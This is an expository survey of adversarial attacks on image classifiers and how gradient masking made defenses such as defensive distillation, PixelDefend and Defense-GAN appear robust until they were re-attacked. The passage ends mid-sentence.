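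where $\partial_j$ is the derivative with respect to pixel $j$. For given logits, a higher temperature therefore makes the output less sensitive to each pixel. The temperature returns to 1 before anyone uses the network, but Papernot and colleagues expected the lower sensitivity to persist in the weights. They acknowledged that this needed more analysis.

The results looked excellent. Their attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, makes large changes to a few pixels, and in these tests it could alter up to 112 pixel values per image. Distillation at temperature 100 cut its success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 1.4 percentage points. The effect also grew with temperature, with the attack's success rate on MNIST falling from 91% at temperature 1 to about 25% at 5 and 1.3% at 20. A steady trend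 like that usually counts as good evidence that a treatment works.

For 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the average gradient in the distilled network was below $10^{-40}$, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network. Papernot and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had become smoother. But they ran their experiments with 32-bit numbers, which lose precision below about $10^{-38}$ and round to zero below about $10^{-45}$, so the attack was following gradients that the hardware could barely represent.

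### Why the gradient disappeared

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed that the argument about sensitivity fails because the logits change with the training temperature. Training rewards the network for giving the right class a probability close to its label, so if softmax divides every logit by 100, the network learns logits about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of the absolute values of the ten logits averaged 5.8 in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in one distilled at temperature 100. Once the temperature goes back to 1, softmax no longer divides these large logits by 100.

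With only two classes, the consequence is easy to calculate. Let $g$ be the gap between the logit of the predicted class and that of the other class. The probability of the predicted class is $p = 1/(1+e^{-g})$, and its gradient with respect to the gap is

$$\frac{dp}{dg} = p(1-p) \approx e^{-g}.$$

| Logit gap $g$ | Exact gradient of the probability | Gradient in 32-bit arithmetic | Gradient of the gap itself |
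|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $6.6 \times 10^{-3}$ | $6.6 \times 10^{-3}$ | 1 |
| 50 | $1.9 \times 10^{-22}$ | $1.9 \times 10^{-22}$ | 1 |
| 500 | $7.1 \times 10^{-218}$ | 0 | 1 |

A gap of 500 is at the high end for the distilled network, since 482 is a sum over all ten logits and the gap between any two of them can't exceed that sum. But a gap of 104 is enough to round the gradient to zero, and a gap of about 17 is enough to round the probability to exactly 1. Suppose the gap shrinks steadily from 500 to 0 as an attacker moves from the original image to the nearest adversarial example. The stored probability doesn't change for the first 97% of the way, so it gives the attacker no information about which direction to move, even though the boundary may be very close.

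An attacker can easily recover the gradient by dividing the logits by 100 before applying softmax, which reduces a gap of 500 between logits to 5. The attacker can also skip softmax and work on the gap directly, since the gradient of the gap with respect to itself is always 1. Neither method changes which class has the highest score, so the real network misclassifies any image that the modified one does.

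Carlini and Wagner tried the division first. With the division and two smaller changes, Papernot and colleagues' own attack on a distilled network produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of MNIST images, changing about 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner warned that this comparison is not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

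In their longer paper a month later, Carlini and Wagner used attacks built on the gap between logits, and these succeeded on every image.

| Distilled at temperature 100 | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate in the original evaluation | 0.45% | 5.11% |
| Success rate of Carlini and Wagner's few-pixel attack | 100% | 100% |
| Average number of pixels that attack changed | 19 | 15 |
| The same for a network without distillation | 16 | 13 |

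Measured by Euclidean distance, the average change rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure nearly doubled, but a change of 0.60 is still too small to see. Carlini and Wagner also repeated the temperature experiment. With the original attack, they got the same steep fall in success rate as the temperature rose. With their own attack, temperature had almost no correlation with the distance to the nearest adversarial example (−0.05). The original trend was therefore real, but it came from higher temperatures weakening one particular attack.

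An attack that uses the logits can still fail. The version of the saliency map attack that uses them also fails on distilled networks, but for a different reason: it gives equal importance to changes in every class score. It will therefore reject a pixel that adds 10 to the target class if the same pixel adds 15 to a class with no chance of winning. Large logits make such mistakes more common. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that distillation also stopped FGSM. Carlini and Wagner found that FGSM remained ineffective even after dividing the logits by the temperature, and they couldn't explain why. This hardly matters for judging robustness, since one successful attack is enough to show that a defense isn't robust.

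Carlini and Wagner also broke the defense without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network and tried them on the distilled one. Examples that only just fool the first network often fail on the second, so they raised $\kappa$, the setting in their attack that controls how much the wrong class must outscore the others. Nearly all examples transferred between two ordinary networks once $\kappa$ reached 20, and to the distilled network once it reached 40.

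The original paper said it was unclear how an attacker could adapt to distillation. In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) later accepted that attackers could evade it, and that it destroyed the gradients attacks rely on without reducing the model's error. They proposed a revised version and tested it with transferred attacks. Carlini and Wagner advised designers to find out why an attack fails before treating its failure as evidence of robustness, because the reason may be superficial.

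### Shattered gradients

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking caused by a defense's design. The term excludes masking that a network learns, for example during adversarial training with a single-step attack. The researchers found obfuscated gradients in seven of the nine ICLR defenses they examined, and described three kinds and a way to overcome each.

Gradients are "shattered" when they don't exist or are wrong. The usual cause is a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding or compressing the image before classification. Numerical errors can also shatter gradients, for example when the network divides by a number very close to zero. Even a differentiable function can have shattered gradients, if following them doesn't raise the loss beyond the immediate neighbourhood of the image.

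An example with one pixel shows both the problem and the solution. Let the classifier round the pixel $x$ to the nearest 0.1, subtract 0.55 and predict "yes" if the result is positive:

$$s(x) = \text{round}(x,\, 0.1) - 0.55.$$

The input is $x = 0.62$ and the attacker's budget is 0.08, so the attacker can choose any value from 0.54 to 0.70. The pixel rounds to 0.6, the score is 0.05, and the answer is "yes". A tiny change to $x$ doesn't alter the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM leaves the pixel at 0.62. If PGD starts at 0.62, it stays there however many steps it takes.

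Now pretend, only when computing the gradient, that rounding returns its input unchanged. The score then appears to be $x - 0.55$, with a gradient of 1, and the attacker knows to lower $x$. Two steps of 0.04 are enough:

| Step | $x$ | Rounded value | True score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.62 | 0.6 | 0.05 | yes |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.6 | 0.05 | yes |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.5 | −0.05 | no |

The first step doesn't change the true score, so an attacker who looked only at the score might give up. But the false gradient still gives the right direction, and the second step changes the answer.

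Rounding added no robustness here, although it did for MNIST digits. The answer changes at $x = 0.55$ with or without rounding.

Athalye and colleagues call this method backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. In the simplest case the defense is a cleaning step $g$ in front of an ordinary classifier $f$, and $g$ returns an image close to the one it received. By the chain rule, the gradient of $f(g(x))$ is the gradient of $f$ multiplied by the derivative of $g$. The first factor is fine and the second is useless. Since $g(x) \approx x$, the attacker replaces the second factor with 1:

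$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

This works because $g$ follows its input over larger distances even when its local derivative is zero. In the example, the rounded value rises by 0.1 for every 0.1 added to $x$, so its average slope is 1. If the output of $g$ isn't close to its input, the attacker needs another smooth function that approximates $g$.

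The attacker uses the substitute only on the backward pass, which computes the gradient, and keeps the real defense on the forward pass, which computes the answer. A poor substitute can therefore waste steps or miss an adversarial example, but it can't produce a false success, because the attacker always checks the result on the real system. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute on both passes, the attack was either many times less effective or didn't work at all. Because the gradient is inexact, the attack usually needs more steps than it would on an ordinary network.

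### Stochastic gradients

Some defenses resize the image by a random amount or switch off random parts of the network on each run, so the gradient changes from one run to the next. An attacker who computes a new gradient at every step gets a noisy signal. An attacker who fixes the random choices gets a clean gradient, but only for those choices, and the resulting image may fail when the defense makes new ones.

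The countermeasure is to attack the average over the random choices. If $t$ is a random transformation drawn from a distribution $D$, the attacker works on the expected output of $f(t(x))$. Athalye and colleagues call this expectation over transformation, or EOT:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim D}\, f(t(x)) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim D}\, \nabla_x f(t(x)) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_i(x)).$$

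The first equality holds because the distribution of random choices doesn't depend on the image, so the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients. The attacker estimates that average from $k$ random draws at every step. The attacker has to know how the defense makes its random choices, but doesn't have to predict them. Carlini and Wagner's earlier attack on the dropout detector used the same idea.

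Averaging helps because the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, while the signal stays the same. Suppose the true gradient for some pixel is 0.1 and the randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. One draw gives the right sign 58% of the time, 25 draws give it 84% of the time, and 100 draws give it 98% of the time. An attack that takes many steps can tolerate some wrong signs. For one of the ICLR defenses, Athalye and colleagues found that ten draws per step were enough.

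This makes an attack slower, but Athalye and colleagues don't count that as robustness. If it takes ten seconds to find an adversarial example for one defense and one second for another, with the same amount of change to the image, the two defenses are equally robust. Randomness can provide some real protection, as it did for the dropout detector, but an evaluator can measure this only after averaging the noise out of the gradient.

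### Vanishing and exploding gradients

The third kind arises when a defense processes each image in a long loop. A cleaning step might use a generative model to search for the realistic image closest to the input, improving its guess hundreds of times. Each round starts from the previous round's result, so the loop behaves like an extremely deep network. To find the gradient with respect to the input image, the attacker has to multiply the derivatives of all the rounds. Over 200 rounds, a factor of 0.9 per round gives about $7 \times 10^{-10}$, and a factor of 1.1 gives about $2 \times 10^{8}$. The first gradient is too small to guide the attack, and the second is accurate only over steps too short to be useful.

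The attacker can avoid the loop by searching only among images that it would leave alone. Call the loop $g$, and suppose there is a differentiable function $h$ that turns a list of numbers $z$ into an image that $g$ doesn't change:

$$x' = h(z), \qquad g(h(z)) = h(z) \ \text{ for all } z.$$

Then $f(g(x')) = f(h(z))$, and the loop drops out of the calculation. This is reparameterization. If a cleaning step turned every two-pixel image into the nearest one with two equal pixels, for example, $h(z) = (z, z)$ would do. If the cleaning step looks for the closest image that a generative model can produce, $h$ can be the generative model itself. The attacker still has to stay near the original image $x$, so the search minimises

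$$\|h(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(h(z)),$$

where $\ell$ is low when the classifier makes the desired mistake and $c$ balances the two aims. Each step now needs the gradient of the generative model only once instead of hundreds of times.

The method works only if $g$ leaves those images unchanged. Athalye and colleagues used it on Defense-GAN, the generative cleaning step for MNIST, and succeeded on every image when they assumed perfect cleaning. The actual defense searched imperfectly and changed the adversarial images slightly, which was enough to undo the attack, so they used BPDA against the real system instead. The method also searches only the range of $h$, so it would miss any image outside that range that might fool the defense with a smaller change.

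### Five warning signs

The designers and evaluators of a defense don't always know that it is masking its gradients. Athalye and colleagues listed five results that should raise suspicion. In the first two, a weaker attacker outperforms a stronger one. The other three are also results that a working attack should not produce.

1. Single-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack can adjust its direction after each step, so in a white-box test it should do at least as well. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck.
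2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, though a white-box attacker could use them too. If examples made on another network work better than a direct attack, the defended network's gradients are probably misleading. Distillation shows this sign, since the original direct attack nearly always failed while transferred examples could succeed nearly every time.
3. Attacks with no limit on the change don't succeed every time. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck, so accuracy should fall to zero.
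4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. A random change is usually far less effective than a chosen one, so if trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget works better than following the gradient, the gradient is no guide. In the rounding example, about one random point in sixteen changes the answer, while FGSM never leaves the starting point.
5. A larger budget doesn't lead to more successes. Every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one, so success should never fall as the budget grows, and should rise clearly when the budget grows a lot.

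Researchers can misread these signs. One of the later defenses that Tramèr and colleagues re-examined in 2020 had reported nearly 40% accuracy at a maximum change of 0.5 per pixel. Its designers cited the falling accuracy curve as crucial evidence against gradient masking. But if pixel values range from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier can give that grey image only one label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. The attack had therefore failed to find adversarial examples that had to exist. Tramèr and colleagues found a numerically very unstable calculation in the code and suspected that it was the cause.

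### Can a defense pass all five checks and still mask its gradients?

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a test that a defense could pass. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that used the list this way, and looks for a defense that passes the test while still relying on masked gradients.

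Popovic and colleagues chose Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise, whose strength is set during training, to either the weights or the outputs of a network's layers. The defense also uses adversarial training, so the right comparison is with an adversarially trained network without noise. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on 100 ImageNet classes and fine-tuned a second network, DeiT-S, on all 1,000. They attacked each with ten-step PGD from five random starting points, first without EOT and then with it, averaging 25 draws per step for the ResNet-50 and 5 for DeiT-S.

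| Accuracy at a maximum change of 4/255 | No attack | PGD | PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 without noise | 78.1% | 50.9% | not needed |
| ResNet-50 with noise in the weights | 82.0% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S without noise | 65.0% | 27.2% | not needed |
| DeiT-S with noise in the weights | 68.8% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

Judged by ordinary PGD, noise made the ResNet-50 almost 10 percentage points more robust. With averaged gradients it turned out to be more than 6 points *less* robust than the network without noise. Popovic and colleagues tested 16 noisy networks, with different placements of the noise and two budgets, and the result reversed in this way for all 16. (With FGSM, seven of the 16 kept a small advantage even after averaging, but FGSM is the weaker attack.)

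They don't explain why noise should do harm. The noise may also have weakened the attack used during adversarial training, so that the networks learned from easier examples. The networks' higher accuracy on unaltered images would fit this explanation, since adversarial training often reduces that accuracy somewhat.

The experiment is an incomplete counterexample because Popovic and colleagues didn't report running all five checks on their own ImageNet networks. They relied on the claim, from the paper that introduced the defense, that it passes them. Their figures confirm the first check, since PGD lowered accuracy more than FGSM in every case, and the defense may well pass the others too. The noise weakened the PGD attack by about 3 to 18 percentage points, but the attack still worked. A partly weakened attack can still beat a single-step one, succeed more often as the perturbation budget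 grows, and reach 100% success when the budget is unlimited, so the five checks are better suited to catching an attack that has failed completely.

Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the list, but warn that even the longer list may miss some cases. The rounding classifier is a simple case that averaging alone can't expose, because it isn't random and every draw gives the same gradient of zero.

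## What happened when the ICLR 2018 defenses were attacked again?

The five warning signs came from a single case study, in which Athalye and colleagues attacked all nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Six failed completely and one failed partly. The attacks did not contradict the robustness claims for the other two, both forms of adversarial training.

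### How the nine were chosen and attacked

Athalye and colleagues left out three accepted papers. Two offered certified defenses. In the third, on ensemble adversarial training, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues claimed security only against black-box attacks.

Athalye and colleagues attacked each defense within the threat model its authors had chosen, including the distance measure and the perturbation budget. Changing an image more than the authors allowed would often fool a defense easily, but it would not disprove their claim. Where authors had claimed robustness on both MNIST and a larger dataset, the rule was to attack only on the larger one. The attacker had the model's weights and knew how the defense drew its random numbers, but not which numbers it would draw. Only four of the nine papers came with complete source code, so Athalye and colleagues published their own reimplementations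 along with the attacks.

| Defense | Dataset | Budget | Accuracy claimed under attack | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (writes each pixel as a string of 0s and 1s) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 50%; 80% with adversarial training | 0%; 30% with adversarial training |
| Stochastic activation pruning (switches off random units) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | single-step test only | 0% |
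| PixelDefend (replaces pixels with more probable ones) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | the designers' own adaptive attack never worked | 5% |
| Random resizing | ImageNet | 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Input transformations (compress or rebuild the image) | ImageNet | 0.01, Euclidean | over 60% | 0% |
| Defense-GAN (swaps the image for a generated one) | MNIST | 0.005, Euclidean | 92% to 99% | 55% |
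| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | claim upheld | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | claim upheld | 15% |

Budgets are maximum changes per pixel unless marked Euclidean, and the two Euclidean budgets use different normalisations. (For input transformations, Athalye and colleagues give 0.005 in their summary and 0.01 in their text.)

The study can show that particular claims were false, but its nine papers cannot establish a failure rate for the whole field. They all came from one conference in one year and had all passed peer review, so they were not a random sample. Even if they were, seven failures out of nine would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 40% to 97%. The study also provides little evidence about how these defenses would do against an attacker without the weights.

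How hard researchers had already attacked their own defense was a better predictor of its survival than dataset size. Na and colleagues, who designed cascade adversarial training, had used Carlini and Wagner's attack and correctly reported only about 15% accuracy, while the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues keeps over 70% at the same budget. Dataset size did not separate the defenses that failed from those that didn't, even though both ImageNet defenses fell to 0% and both claims that survived were about CIFAR-10.

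### Thermometer encoding

*Thermometer Encoding*, by Buckman, Roy and colleagues, replaced each pixel value with a row of binary digits that fills with 1s from the left. With ten levels, a pixel of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The aim was to break the nearly linear behaviour that Goodfellow, a co-author, and others had earlier blamed for adversarial examples. The paper tested the encoding on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

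Ordinary gradient descent doesn't work on an input made of zeros and ones. Buckman and colleagues therefore built an iterative attack, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA), and used it to test their networks and to generate examples for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under this attack was 50% with the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training added.

Their own black-box test should have raised doubts about the 80%. Adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced the encoded network's accuracy to 67%, so its robust accuracy could be at most 67%, regardless of the LS-PGA result.

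Athalye and colleagues replaced each hard step in the encoding with a smooth ramp when computing gradients. Without adversarial training, accuracy fell to 1% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. With adversarial training, they first reproduced the 80% accuracy against LS-PGA, then lowered it to 30% with their own attack.

That is worse than adversarial training without any encoding, which kept 47%. The weak attack had inflated the test result and also given the network poor examples to learn from. The defense had appeared to score 33 percentage points higher than plain adversarial training, but it actually scored 17 points lower.

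*Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) describes another way to attack a thermometer-encoded CIFAR-10 network. The attack trains substitute models for the network and creates adversarial examples on those, so it doesn't need a gradient through the encoding.

### Random resizing and the other randomized defenses

In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used ImageNet from the start. Their defense requires no retraining of the classifier. It enlarges a 299×299 image to a random size of up to 330×330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a black 331×331 frame. There are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position.

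They considered three attackers. One ignores the randomness, one attacks a single fixed pattern, and one attacks 21 fixed patterns together. For the Inception v3 network, the defense kept the following accuracy on images that the network had originally classified correctly:

| Attack | Randomness ignored | One pattern | 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, maximum change 10/255 | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
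| DeepFool (iterative) | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner (iterative) | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

Xie and colleagues acknowledged that the strongest attacker would consider every pattern, but called this "computationally impossible" and added that such an attack "may not even converge". Their own results suggested otherwise. Increasing the number of patterns considered from one to 21 had already cut accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack by more than 34 percentage points. On those 21 patterns, the attack left just 0.6% accuracy, so it was evidently not hard to find one image that fooled the model under many patterns.

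The single-step attack, FGSM, also did much better than the two iterative ones, which is another of the warning signs. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because FGSM uses its whole budget while the iterative attacks search for the smallest Euclidean change that works. Resizing can easily push an image back across the decision boundary if it has barely crossed it. Still, nobody had run an iterative attack that used the full per-pixel budget.

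Athalye and colleagues drew new random patterns at every step and averaged the gradients, so they didn't need all 12,528 patterns at once. They produced the chosen wrong label every time and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten runs. Their perturbation budget of 0.031 was also smaller than the 10/255, or 0.039, used for the original 32.8% accuracy.

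Their figure is for Inception v3 without adversarial training. Xie and colleagues had recommended combining resizing with an adversarially trained network, which kept at least 86.1% accuracy in their tests. Athalye and colleagues give no number for that combination. It had come second of 107 entries in a defense contest at the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference (*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, 2018), while adversarial training alone came 56th. The organisers scored each defense against 156 attacks, but the scoring formula applies every defense to the same attacked images, so none of those attacks was made specifically for this defense.

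The other ImageNet defense came from Guo and colleagues, who tried five ways of processing an image before classifying it. The simplest were cropping, reducing the number of colours and JPEG compression. Of the two strongest, one dropped random pixels and filled them in smoothly, and the other, called quilting, rebuilt the image from small patches of clean images. Accuracy stayed above 60% with the best of them. Guo and colleagues' own white-box attacks failed, and they thought it "particularly crucial" that the attacker couldn't see the random choices. Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over those choices and reduced accuracy to 0%, again making the model give a wrong label they had picked in advance.

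Stochastic activation pruning is a form of dropout in which a unit's chance of being switched off depends on the size of its output. Dhillon and colleagues had tested it on CIFAR-10 only against attacks that take a single gradient step. A single step computed from one random draw is about the weakest test of a randomized network. The later attack averaged gradients over ten random draws at each step and fixed a division by numbers close to zero. It reduced accuracy to 9% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

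### PixelDefend

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) trained a PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and found that adversarial images were usually less probable under this model than ordinary ones. Their defense therefore goes through an image pixel by pixel and replaces each value with the most probable one within 16 brightness levels of the original. An ordinary classifier then labels the result.

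On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8 brightness levels (0.031), Song and colleagues reported 46% accuracy for a normally trained network. Their headline figure was 70%, for a network adversarially trained on FGSM examples. Both figures were measured against attacks that used the classifier's weights but did not target the cleaning step.

Song and colleagues did try one attack on the whole system, unrolling the cleaning step into a single very deep network and running an iterative attack through it. The gradients vanished, and the attack returned images "identical to the original images". They offered this as evidence that adversarial examples for the combined system are hard to find, but the attack hadn't searched beyond the original images, so its failure doesn't support that claim. PGD got stuck in the same way on the rounding classifier, even though an adversarial example was two steps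 away.

Song and colleagues also argued that an attack would be slow, taking about ten hours for 100 images on one graphics card, or six minutes per image. That would be tedious for a researcher with 10,000 test images but would not stop someone who wants to fool the system once. Their last argument was that the classifier and the generative model had been trained separately, so a change that fools one is less likely to work on the other. This is plausible, but only a working attack could have tested it. They seem to have known this, since they promised to release their code and invited others to attack it.

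With BPDA, Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy from 46% to 9%. They used a newer generative model, PixelCNN++, because a trained copy was available, so the system they broke was not exactly the original.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" found that adding PixelDefend to a network trained with the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues made it no more robust. Song and colleagues had reported 70% accuracy for PixelDefend with a network trained on FGSM examples instead. But in their tests, the FGSM-trained network without PixelDefend had 0% accuracy under the strongest attack at the same perturbation budget, so there is little reason to expect the 70% to hold up.

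### Defense-GAN

The one partial failure was *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018), on MNIST. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator learns to turn a short list of random numbers into a realistic image. Given an input, the defense searches for the numbers that generate the image closest to it, using 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting points. The classifier receives only that generated image.

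Their results for one MNIST classifier, which they call A, show two of the warning signs:

| Attack on classifier A with Defense-GAN | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.7% |
| FGSM, transferred from another network | 91% to 93% |
| FGSM, white-box | 98.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner, white-box | 98.9% |

Transferred adversarial examples lowered accuracy more than direct ones did. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which has no fixed limit on the size of the change to the input, barely lowered it.

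Samangouei and colleagues attributed the white-box results to the search loop. They wrote that the defense was resilient because an attacker would have to "un-roll" all 200 steps to obtain a gradient. This explains only why the gradient is hard to compute. Adversarial examples could still exist, so the explanation should have prompted a different kind of attack. Samangouei and colleagues pointed out that accuracy under white-box FGSM was 94.7% with 25 search steps and 98.8% with 200. However, a longer search also finds a better match for the image, so the comparison can't separate real robustness from a better-hidden gradient. Against transferred examples, on another classifier, more steps stopped helping at around 400, and by 1,600 accuracy had fallen from 93% to 91%. They attributed this to the search reproducing some of the adversarial noise.

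Athalye and colleagues attacked through the generator, a method that would succeed every time against a perfect search. The adversarial examples they found were about 1.46 times as far from the originals as those for an undefended network, and each took less than a minute to find. Ilyas and colleagues had independently developed a nearly identical defense and found it vulnerable to the same attack.

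The real search is too imprecise for that attack to work. Against the actual defense, Athalye and colleagues succeeded on only 45% of images, with changes of up to 0.0051 on their per-pixel scale. They convert this to a Euclidean distance of about 3.9, roughly the size at which Carlini and Wagner thought people would start to notice something wrong with a digit. Defense-GAN held up better than the other six defenses, but it was tested on the easiest dataset, and its 55% accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on its robustness.

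In the version they posted in May 2018, Samangouei and colleagues also reported white-box results for telling men from women in 64×64 colour photographs of faces. Accuracy was 75% to 82% under Carlini and Wagner's attack. Athalye and colleagues did not attack the face classifier, although their rule of choosing the larger dataset seems to favour it.

### The authors' side

Athalye and colleagues discussed the defenses with at least one author from five of the seven papers whose methods they broke. Two of the groups raised objections that affect how to interpret the results.

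Ma and colleagues said that they had never meant local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) as a defense. LID estimates how many directions the data spread out in around an image. If $r_i(x)$ is the distance from image $x$ to its $i$-th nearest neighbour in a batch of clean images, measured in the outputs of one of the network's layers, then

$$\text{LID}(x) = \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\big(r_k(x)/r_i(x)\big)}.$$

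Three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give an estimated dimension of about 1.4. Distances of 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 19, because nearly equal distances are typical of a space with many dimensions. Ma and colleagues found higher estimates for adversarial images than for ordinary ones, and trained a classifier to tell them apart.

They had also tried to evade it by adding a penalty for high LID to an attack with no limit on the size of the change. The attack never succeeded, and by the warning signs, that means the search was stuck. The penalty's gradient depends on which neighbours are currently nearest, and those change as the attack alters the image.

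Athalye and colleagues didn't try to repair the gradient. They made high-confidence adversarial examples for the classifier, ignoring the detector entirely, and the detector passed 97% of them, compared with 98% of unmodified images. Accuracy fell to 2% at a budget of 0.015. (Their summary gives 5% at the larger budget of 0.031, which must be a looser bound.)

One could fairly drop LID from the count of broken defenses, which would leave six out of eight, one of them only partly broken. The attack still matters for Ma and colleagues' more modest aim of learning what adversarial examples are like, because a high LID may be a by-product of the particular attacks they studied, as were the unusual border pixels that the PCA detector picked up on MNIST.

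The other objection came from Guo and colleagues, who proposed the input transformations. They suggested that their defense may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how the quilting works. The defender would have to hide more than the random draws, because Athalye and colleagues broke the defense without knowing those in advance. The white-box attack did not test whether hiding more would meet Carlini and colleagues' standard for what a defense may keep secret, so the suggestion would need its own evaluation.

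## What went wrong when defenses were scaled to ImageNet?

Attacks reduced the accuracy of both ICLR 2018 defenses tested on ImageNet to 0%, but neither defense relied on adversarial training, the approach that had held up best on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, adversarial training with a strong attack took more compute than most groups had, and networks trained on an attack that needed less compute learned to make that attack ineffective instead of becoming robust.

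### The cost of training on a strong attack

An ordinary training update needs one gradient computation. Adversarial training with a $k$-step attack needs about $k+1$, one for each attack step and one for the weights. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (Summers and Dinneen, 2019) gives 5 to 20 as the usual number of steps, so training takes roughly 6 to 21 times as much computation. That is practical on MNIST. On ImageNet, training in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) took about six days on 53 machines with one graphics card each. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) later used 30 attack steps, and training each network took 38 hours or more on 128 graphics cards.

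Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) made the first attempt at this scale in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet and replaced half the images in each batch with attacked versions. Their attack, a variant of FGSM, changed every pixel in a single step to push the network's prediction towards the class it had rated least likely. They drew a new limit on the change per pixel for each image, up to 16 of the 256 brightness levels, because a network trained with one fixed limit became robust only to attacks of that size.

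| Accuracy on ImageNet | Budget of 2 levels | Budget of 16 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step attack, ordinary training | 30.8% | 29.5% |
| Single-step attack, adversarial training | 73.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative attack, ordinary training | 23.3% | 0.7% |
| Iterative attack, adversarial training | 29.1% | 1.5% |

The network was almost as accurate against the single-step attack as on unaltered images, where its accuracy was 77.6%. Against the iterative version of the same attack, it did barely better than an ordinary network. Against a second iterative attack, which had no target class, it did slightly worse at the largest budget, with 23.2% accuracy compared to the ordinary network's 25.9%.

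Kurakin and colleagues reported all of this. They had also tried training on iterative attacks, but this took a lot of computation and lowered accuracy on ordinary images without making the networks robust. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" reported that a network trained and tested with plain FGSM was more accurate on attacked images (87.0%) than on the originals (76.6%) when the attack could change each pixel by up to 16 levels. The paper called this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its change, and the change is so simple and predictable that the network can learn to read the label from it. The effect disappeared with an attack that did not use the true label.

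The researchers then checked an MNIST network from the original FGSM work and found label leaking there too, but for only 79 of 10,000 test images. Ordinary attack errors far outnumbered these cases, so nobody had noticed them. On ImageNet, the same flaw was large enough to make accuracy higher under attack than without one.

Kurakin and colleagues wrongly concluded that their network had some indirect protection against black-box attackers. Among examples that had fooled one undefended network, 47% to 59% of those made with FGSM, a single-step attack, also fooled another, compared with 9% to 15% of those made with the iterative least-likely-class attack. Their network resisted single-step attacks, and the iterative attacks that beat it seemed to transfer badly. But they had measured that resistance using examples computed on the network itself, and single-step examples computed on other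 networks turned out to be more harmful.

### How a network can make the attack weak

Tramèr and colleagues explained both the failure against iterative attacks and the mistaken conclusion about black-box attacks. Adversarial training with a single-step attack lowers the loss only at the one point that attack chooses, $x_{\text{FGSM}}$, which need not be the worst allowed change. A flexible enough network can do this in two ways. It can become robust, so that no allowed change causes a high loss, or it can arrange its gradients so that the attack chooses badly:

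$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

Tramèr and colleagues call this a degenerate minimum. The training loss is as low as it would be for a robust network, but the true worst-case loss can be very high.

Suppose the attacker may change one pixel by up to 0.1 in either direction, and the loss is made up of straight lines between these points:

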